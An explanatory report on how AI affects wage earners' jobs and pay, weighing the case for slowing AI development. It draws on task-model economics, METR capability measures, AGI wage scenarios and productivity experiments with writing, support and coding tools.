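# How AI affects ordinary workers, and whether slowing its development would protect them

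## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes software, drafts documents, answers customers' questions and does other office work that employers until recently paid people to do. Economists, technology executives and politicians disagree about how this will affect employment and pay. Some people want to slow AI down, for reasons ranging from lost jobs to human extinction. For ordinary workers, meaning people who live on wages, the main questions are how AI affects them and whether slowing its development would protect them. Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) point out that no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI has shown up so far. Much of the argument is therefore about what will happen next and how fast.

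### Workers, jobs and tasks

Ordinary workers are people who get most of their income from wages and own little capital, such as shares, rental property or a business. By this definition, a well-paid programmer with a mortgage and few savings is an ordinary worker, and a landlord with a modest income is not. The definition matters because a technology can make a country richer while lowering the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Someone who loses a job to AI might still be better off overall if they own a lot of shares, but not if the job was all they had. According to SIEPR's *AI's on the job*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told a 2026 conference that he was fairly confident AI would create wealth but "really concerned that it's not going to be evenly distributed".

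A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. AI takes over individual tasks, and the effect on the job depends on how easily those tasks can be separated from the rest. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the example of a financial manager who builds financial models and also makes investment decisions. The manager could hand the modelling to AI and keep the decisions, but may still want to work through the model to understand its assumptions, or to have an analyst available to explain the first draft.

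In another of Tawil's examples, a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee who oversees them. The cashiers experience displacement, which is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people did. Overseeing the kiosks is a new task, meaning work for people that did not exist before the technology spread. New tasks can offset displacement, but in this case they create only one job for the four lost.

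### What AI can do and what employers use it for

By late 2026 the best public AI models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this ability by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon at 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and found that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In October, AI agents (programs that carry out many steps unaided) at the developer OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research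 acceleration* (2026). Models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also appears to be speeding up its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which the developer Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

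METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can do a whole job. The test tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the organisation, whereas experienced staff draw on years of context. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve working with other people and towards goals that a program cannot score.

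Tawil describes two tests from other kinds of work that support the same conclusion. In the first, OpenAI's economists collected tasks averaging seven hours each from 44 occupations, and expert judges rated the output of a model released in March 2026 as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The second used whole freelance projects that take a person several days, and the best system in March 2026 matched the human standard on about 4% of them. Newer models have since been released, so neither score describes the best current systems. But the gap between the scores is a reason not to treat success on well-specified tasks as success at a job.

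In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from real research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks on which AI succeeds four times in five, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Even at OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026).

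Researchers often describe occupations by their AI exposure, which is the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, by some stated measure. Exposure is different from what employers use AI for, and estimates of it depend on the measure chosen. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures. Two track what people do with AI assistants. The other three rely respectively on experts' opinions of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The theoretical measures give higher scores because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI or would find it worth the cost. A worker may therefore be rated "highly exposed" even if their employer has never bought an AI tool. Slok found that the measures disagreed most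 about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs that people most want to flag as at risk.

The obstacles that keep a capable model from changing a workplace are mostly mundane. Tawil lists company data scattered across old, incompatible systems, uncertainty about who is liable when AI makes a costly mistake, and the need to check work that is right 99 times in 100 when nobody knows which item is wrong. Some firms will clear these obstacles in months, and others may take many years.

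### Slowing development and slowing adoption

A development slowdown is a delay or halt in building more capable AI models. An adoption slowdown is a delay or limit on employers' use of AI, whatever models exist. A government might try to slow development by capping the computing power companies use to train models, or by requiring a licence before training. It might try to slow adoption by taxing the use of machines or AI in place of workers (an automation tax), or by reserving certain decisions for people. Professional licensing in medicine, law and finance already restricts which tasks AI may legally perform, though its purpose is not to save jobs. Current US policy seeks to accelerate both development and use, as Tawil notes.

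The two kinds of slowdown can affect workers differently. If laboratories stopped releasing new models, employers could still spend years finding uses for the existing ones. Limits on workplace use would still allow laboratories to build stronger models, and if a government later lifted those limits, the displacement they had delayed might happen all at once.

### The argument for a slowdown

The case for slowing AI development in order to protect ordinary workers needs five premises.

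1. AI lowers employment or pay for some workers.
2. Much of the harm comes from speed, because workers need time to move to other work.
3. Slower development of AI would mean slower displacement in workplaces.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the gains delayed, and no cheaper measure protects workers as well.
5. Governments can enforce the slowdown without leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms that the restriction does not reach.

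The opening premise is consistent with AI helping most workers, and it covers lost pay as well as lost jobs. The unemployment rate alone can understate the damage because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so economists also watch the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

Whether slowing AI would protect workers depends on the reallocation rate, the share of affected workers who move to unaffected work each year. Suppose that AI eliminates 1,000 jobs and that half of those out of work find new jobs each year. If all the jobs go at once, 1,000 people are out of work at the start, 500 a year later and 250 the year after that. If 100 jobs go each year for ten years, the number out of work never exceeds 200. But the total time out of work is 2,000 worker-years in both cases, because each person still takes two years on average to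 find a new job. At a fixed reallocation rate, a slowdown therefore postpones and spreads out the time people spend out of work without reducing the total. It reduces the total only if the slower pace itself helps, whether because fewer people compete for the same vacancies, because older workers can retire from a shrinking trade while young people avoid entering it, or because retraining has time to work. A slowdown could also reduce suffering if mass unemployment damages towns or public finances in ways that the same losses spread over a decade would not.

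Whether slower AI development would slow displacement depends on what is keeping employers from replacing workers with AI. If they are waiting for models that can manage a multi-day project, building those models later delays the loss of work. If today's models are good enough but old software and legal caution are delaying their use, a development slowdown might change little for years. The obstacle may differ by industry.

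Weighing AI's harms against its gains is partly a value judgment, because the people who lose from AI are often not the people who benefit. Ordinary workers may do both, since they also buy the goods and services that AI might make cheaper or better. Kweilin Ellingrud and Anu Madgavkar of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, argue that productivity growth with AI's help may be the only way to keep living standards rising as populations shrink, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Even if the harms outweigh the gains, a slowdown would still have to be better than alternatives such as wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay.

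Leakage can undo either kind of slowdown. Developers might move to a country without restrictions, or foreign rivals might carry on. If one country limits the use of AI, its firms may lose business to automated competitors abroad, and its workers could lose their jobs to AI anyway. Transformer raises this danger for a future in which AI can automate work completely. A milder form does not require complete automation. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described to Transformer how firms in the Philippines and similar markets use AI to cut prices, which puts pressure on American companies.

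A proposal to slow adoption directly can do without the link between development and displacement, but it still needs the other four premises.

### What people expect

Expectations about AI and work fall into three broad groups.

Many economists and forecasters expect ordinary technological change, in which some jobs disappear, others grow and most people adjust. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point during the transition, according to Transformer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect large effects that take decades to arrive. Tawil calls people who hold this view "the patient", and finds that they regard attempts to limit AI's development or spread as premature and probably counterproductive. Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen reach a similar conclusion because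 they expect AI to advance quickly and create more work than it destroys.

Others expect severe disruption. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei knows the technology unusually well but also has a commercial interest in how powerful it seems. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the US senator Bernie Sanders have given similar warnings. The economist Anton Korinek, now on leave at Anthropic, told Transformer that intelligent machines might learn any newly invented job better than people can, which would leave workers "nothing to switch to". If he is right, a slowdown would only postpone the loss of jobs, which weakens the usual argument that it would give workers time to move to new ones.

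The remaining view, which may be the most common among academic economists, is that it is too early to tell. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. "It is too early to know," wrote Aaron Edlin of Berkeley. The same panel was much less hesitant about pay, and more than half agreed that AI would damage the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers. An economist can therefore doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment and still accept that it will hurt some people.

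These groups overlap, and people move between them. In late 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs within a decade. In July 2026 he signed a statement saying that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it was released, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within days. The statement describes what AI "may" and "could" do, so people who are unsure could also sign it. It calls for research and for institutions that would steer AI towards complementing workers, but not for a slowdown.

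### Which evidence bears on which premise

No single kind of evidence can test the whole argument. Payroll records can show that a firm employs fewer clerks than it did, but not whether an international agreement on AI would hold. A historical case of a banned machine may show how people got around the ban, but it can't be used to estimate how many clerks AI will displace.

| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | What it leaves open |
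|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Harm to some workers (1); the role of speed (2) | How large the effects are |
| Experiments that give AI to some workers and not others | Harm to some workers (1); the gains a slowdown would delay (4) | Whether employers respond to higher output by hiring fewer people |
| Payroll and government records | Harm to some workers (1) | Whether AI or something else caused a change, and what later models will do |
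| Surveys of employers and workers | The link from new models to workplaces (3) | Whether people describe their own use of AI accurately |
| History of earlier technologies | The role of speed (2) | Whether AI resembles those technologies |
| Models of policy | The role of speed (2); harms against gains (4) | Whether the models' assumptions fit the real economy |
| Forecasts | Harm to some workers (1); the link from new models to workplaces (3) | Whether the forecasters are right |
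| Cases in which governments or workers held a technology back | The link from restriction to workplaces (3); enforcement (5) | Whether software is easier to move or hide than earlier technologies |

*AI is making economists get creative* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) observes that AI could affect jobs very quickly, while the figures economists use to detect those effects often arrive late. Records that show little disruption are therefore good evidence about the period they cover, but weak evidence about models that employers have only just begun to use. Korinek concludes that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is a reason to prepare early, but wage insurance and retraining are also ways to prepare, and uncertainty alone is not a reason to choose a slowdown over them.

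## Economic theory of how automation changes jobs and pay

Economic theory can explain why a machine that does part of a job sometimes raises the pay of the people who do the rest and sometimes lowers it, but it can't predict how many jobs AI will eliminate. Theory also suggests that the speed of automation matters however quickly people find new work, because wages depend on how much capital a country has, and capital takes time to build up.

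### The task model

Much recent work on automation builds on a model by Daron Acemoglu and the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, making any product requires completing a set of tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. Automation means that machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before.

Staff at an insurance office read claims, check them against the policy and talk to customers. If software takes over the checking, the office can handle the same number of claims with fewer people. This effect, called displacement, lowers the demand for labour. But each claim now costs less to handle. If the insurer cuts its premiums, customers will buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, and employers will need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Economists call this the productivity effect. The extra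 jobs may be in other industries, such as restaurants. The software may also create new tasks, such as reviewing disputed decisions, and these tasks would restore some of the lost demand for labour.

NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* explains that, leaving new tasks aside, automation puts downward pressure on wages when displacement outweighs the productivity effect and raises demand for labour when the productivity effect is larger. Displacement is large when machines take over much of what people did. The productivity effect is large when machines are much cheaper than people and buyers respond strongly to lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019 that new tasks always raise demand for labour in the model. New tasks also raise labour's share of income, which automation always lowers, even where it raises wages.

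Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to industry data and traced three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. New tasks have mattered greatly over the long run. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. But displaced workers may be unable to do the new work. After 1980, machines mostly took over production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more formal education.

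### How employment depends on demand

When workers in an occupation become more productive, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. Suppose that labour is the only cost of a service, that wages stay the same and that customers receive all the savings. If output per worker rises by a factor of A, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. Let e be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales rise by a factor of A^e. The number of workers needed is sales divided by output per worker, so employment changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e-1).

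Suppose AI allows each of 100 translators to produce 25% more, so that A = 1.25 and the price falls by 20%.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Change in sales | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | 89 |
| 1 | +25% | 100 |
| 2 | +56% | 125 |

Employment falls by about 11% in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises by 25% in the third. Larger productivity gains make these changes larger. If output per translator rose fivefold, the 100 jobs would become 45 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 500 at an elasticity of 2.

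How much demand rises when prices fall, known as its price elasticity, depends on the buyers. A household files one tax return a year however little it costs, but a company that could get software for a fifth of the price might order far more of it. Demand can also stop growing once buyers have as much as they want. Employment in an occupation might therefore grow when AI first lowers the price of its work and shrink when later models lower it again.

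The formula assumes that labour is the only cost, which is rarely true. If wages make up half the cost of a translation and the other half doesn't change, the same 25% rise in output per worker cuts the price by 10% instead of 20%. With an elasticity of 2, employment then falls by about 1% instead of rising by 25%. Prices may fall even less because firms with few competitors can keep the savings as profit and because AI itself costs money. The formula ignores new tasks and jobs in other industries, and it no longer applies if AI does the whole job, because sales can then grow without any workers. It also ignores timing, since an employer can cut staff within months, while customers may take years to find new uses for a cheaper service.

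Some of the adjustment can also happen through wages. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of electricians who get a faster tool for stripping cable. If the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount installed rises, the electricians' wages fall, even though the tool has not automated any of their tasks.

### Which tasks the machines take

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the two occupations diverged because computers took over the easier tasks of accounting clerks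 and the harder tasks of inventory clerks.

In the expertise model, workers must be able to do every task in their occupation that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left workers the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did could earn more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and left workers the counting and stocking. Many more people could do those tasks, and their competition held down pay. The task model covers automation's effect on how much labour employers want, and the expertise model adds its effect on how many people can do the job.

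In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in these descriptions, on the theory that describing specialised tasks takes rare words whose field is easy to guess. Wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations typically vary. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from pay.

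Employment in the two clerk occupations may have changed for other reasons. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may have declined because businesses need only so much bookkeeping, a possibility they exclude from their model by assuming an elasticity above 1. Online shopping also expanded warehouse work, which probably added jobs for inventory clerks. The wider pattern across occupations is harder to attribute to other causes. Using only the routine tasks each occupation contained in 1977, Autor and Thompson could predict whether its expertise requirements and pay would later rise or fall.

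The argument shows why measures of AI exposure can mislead. Two occupations with the same score may have opposite prospects, and even the same task can matter more in one job than in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that does it well helps the professor but threatens the assistant's job.

AI may often take over the harder part of a job. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that guides an untrained person through aircraft maintenance, step by step. Airlines would no longer have a reason to pay for certified expertise, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Something similar probably happened to taxi drivers. Navigation and ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about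 60% while their earnings fell relative to the average.

The new drivers were mostly ordinary workers too. Slowing the apps' spread would have protected existing drivers' pay partly by keeping other people out of the occupation. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always raises total output but never makes everyone better off. The theory therefore supports the claim that AI will harm some workers, but it doesn't imply that stopping AI would help workers as a group.

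### Automation that barely saves money

Suppose a machine can do a task for $29 that a person used to do for $30. The worker loses $30 of work, and the firm and its customers gain $1. If the machine costs $3 instead, the worker loses the same $30, but the firm and its customers have $27 to spend on other things, and some of that spending will pay for other people's work. In the task model, displacement is the same in both cases, but the productivity effect is much larger in the second.

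Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that take over workers' tasks but cut costs only slightly, giving firms no reason to hire more people or pay them more. Acemoglu's examples, in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, are self-checkout and automated telephone menus. AI that writes a barely adequate report for slightly less than an employee's wage would also be one.

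AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should hope AI becomes far better than people at the jobs it takes, because better machines make their output cheaper and people then spend a larger share of their money on whatever machines still do badly. For example, corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, where machines do most of the work, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4 because transport, packaging, shops and other steps need more labour. Computers are widespread, yet American businesses' spending on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of the country's output.

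In a simple example, how automation affects a worker's pay depends on whether they can change jobs. Suppose that half of all workers write software and half provide care, that they all earn the same, and that people always want one unit of software with each unit of care. AI then learns to write software. Carers earn the same as before but pay less for software. A programmer who retrains as a carer earns the same as other carers, while one who can't retrain can charge no more than the AI costs for the same work.

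| Cost of AI compared with a programmer | What carers' pay can buy, including former programmers' | What the pay of programmers who can't move can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 105 | 95 |
| 10% | 182 | 18 |
| 1% | 198 | 2 |

The better AI gets, the more workers in other jobs gain, as do displaced workers who can move into those jobs. Displaced workers who can't move lose more. If AI displaces programmers and none of them can retrain as carers, the country produces no more care than before. Extra software is useless without more care, so the carers gain entirely at the programmers' expense.

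The example also assumes that newcomers don't depress carers' pay. With prices unchanged, carers would be worse off than before AI if their pay fell by more than 5% in the 90% case, or by almost half in the 1% case. Expensive, mediocre AI can therefore leave even the workers it doesn't replace worse off. The result would also be less favourable if people used cheap software instead of human care, or if AI learned to provide care itself. AI Frontiers accepts that rapid job losses could overwhelm workers and that full automation would leave them with a tiny share of income.

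A slowdown that held AI at a stage where it barely outperforms people could prolong the period in which it displaces workers for little benefit. But society would lose little from slowing the adoption of only barely productive uses, if a government could identify them.

### Wages when AI can do almost any task

The analysis so far assumes that people always have other work to move to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens as that work runs out. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In their model, tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the others.

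As machines become able to do more tasks, capital spreads over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Labour stays scarce, and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital, as long as there is more capital in each automated task than labour in each remaining one. This condition is K/L > Φ/(1-Φ), where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, the condition fails once machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. From then on, an extra unit of labour is worth no more than an extra unit of capital, even though machines still can't do about 9% of tasks at that point.

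Wages start to fall before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which assumes a fixed amount of capital, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Rising pay in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

Capital does not stay fixed, however. Automation makes it more profitable, so people invest more, and the added capital makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so that some always remain. Wages then keep growing in the long run if that percentage is lower than the rate at which capital can grow. The values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations put capital growth at 18% a year, and their formulas then give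 these results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 18% | 0% |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the return on capital and stay there |

Faster automation therefore helps workers up to a point, then helps them less, and finally hurts them. The percentages are not forecasts, since no large economy has sustained growth of 18% a year, and wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation if capital grew more slowly. Korinek also writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline if automation is too quick, "even if full automation is never reached".

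This is a second reason to think the speed of automation matters. Korinek and Suh's main model treats all workers as identical and lets them change tasks instantly, so nobody spends time unemployed or retraining. Wages can still collapse in the model if machines take over tasks faster than investors can build capital. Difficulty in finding new work would add to workers' losses.

Whether slower automation would prevent a fall in wages or only postpone it depends on whether there is some human work that machines can never do. Korinek and Suh simulate two scenarios in which machines can eventually do all of it. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In both scenarios, a slowdown protects wages only for as long as it lasts. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves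 a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up. Slower automation might avoid much of that temporary collapse, and economists have used models in which a government chooses the speed of automation to study this possibility.

Other assumptions lead to different results. If production also needs minerals or other resources whose supply can't grow, wages eventually fall even when machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, where such resources earn a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years. If AI automates research as well, productivity may rise so quickly that wages recover even after machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh do not model scarce resources and automated research together. When they allow workers' skills to differ, a shrinking group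 of the most skilled may earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what it would cost to use machines instead.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about total wages but a bleak one about workers' share of income. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work and that computing power will grow without limit. Computing still costs money, so people can earn a wage by doing work that would otherwise require it. If replacing a bookkeeper takes $40,000 of computing a year, employers will pay a bookkeeper at most $40,000. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but employers would automate those jobs too if pay exceeded the cost of the computing. Since computing power keeps growing and the amount of human work doesn't,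 workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo argues that total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AGI, because a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If markets don't move them there, they must be producing at least as much where they are. This protects workers as a group, but some could still lose heavily. The argument also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed scarce land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds.

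That condition explains why his result differs from Korinek and Suh's. In their model, workers already depend on capital before AGI arrives, and automation raises the price of capital. Workers who returned to the old way of producing would have to rent their machines at the new price, so they would still earn the lower wage. Real workers use buildings, vehicles and energy, so Restrepo's guarantee is weaker in practice, although he argues that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

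Restrepo also shows that the path to AGI depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate each kind of work only once they can afford the computing. Total wages rise throughout, while the pay of particular groups dips gradually as AI takes over some of their tasks. If computing is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to make AI do the work, each breakthrough can eliminate a type of work overnight, and the affected workers' pay may fall suddenly. Stopping companies from improving their models while they keep building data centres could therefore make the eventual change more abrupt. Limiting computing power would be more likely to keep it gradual.

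## Experiments on workers who are given AI

In most experiments since 2023, workers have produced more with AI than without it. The gain varies widely with the task, the worker and what researchers count as output. These experiments measure output per worker, which is only one step in the theory of how automation changes jobs and pay.

Researchers have used three main designs. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets AI, so later differences between the groups are probably due to AI. In a staggered rollout, workers start using AI on different dates, and researchers compare those who have it with colleagues who don't yet. This comparison is less reliable if the best workers start early. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers follow people as they take up AI. They may mistake other changes for the effects of AI, although matching each user with a similar non-user reduces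 this problem.

### Writing and customer support

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports a randomised online trial in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time on average. The quality of their work rose by 18% and the differences between workers shrank, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Because the researchers set the tasks, the trial can't measure how much of a normal working week consists of writing that ChatGPT can speed up.

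*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied the staggered rollout of an AI tool among 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. The AI suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 24% more issues per hour in a simple comparison, but some of them had been faster to begin with. When the researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance and allowed for growing experience, the gain fell to 15%, the figure they published in 2025.

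Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. They also seem to have learned from it, because they still worked faster during outages than they had before they got the AI. Customers treated them more politely, and fewer new agents quit.

### Coding assistants

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers who had GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed, completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Microsoft and Accenture ran randomised trials, while the third company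 introduced Copilot in stages over two months. The researchers could count completed tasks but couldn't see the code, so they don't know whether its quality changed.

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster.

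METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers from the first trial needed 18% less time and the 47 new ones needed 4% less, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants admitted withholding tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger than the trial measured. The slowdown measured with the tools of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence of how AI affects experienced programmers now.

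Other ways of measuring the gain also have problems. In February 2026 METR used AI to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for tasks they had done with a coding agent. The estimates implied that the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the true gain. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one.

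### More code than finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through a staggered rollout in which they largely chose when to start. The monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

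AI may account for only part of that doubling. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically firm. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so most employers should probably expect a smaller gain.

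The typical pull request became larger, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the added code was useful.

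Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether extra code becomes software that people can use. Their study is a before-and-after comparison of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, each matched with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and also adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, meaning finished versions ready for users, rose by only 30%.

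| Measure of output | Multiple of its earlier level with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, if finished software depends equally on the amount of code, X, and the amount of human review, H, and both start at 1, this elasticity makes output (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(-1/3). Doubling the code without adding any review raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code adds almost nothing more. The limit would rise if AI took over more of the review.

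More software doesn't necessarily bring users more benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after release. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Still, if a slowdown had held back AI coding tools, the public would so far have lost much less than the growth in code suggests.

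The two studies differ on how much improvements in AI models matter, which matters for whether slowing development would slow change at work. The study by He and colleagues found that output grew as developers used AI more, but that AI users gained no more than non-users after three releases of new models. But few developers were still working without AI by then, and the comparison can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains with each generation of tools, and increases that coincided with major model launches. Their evidence on this point is stronger because it covers the whole change from code completion to agents. Together, the studies suggest that progress in AI and growing use of existing tools can each raise output.

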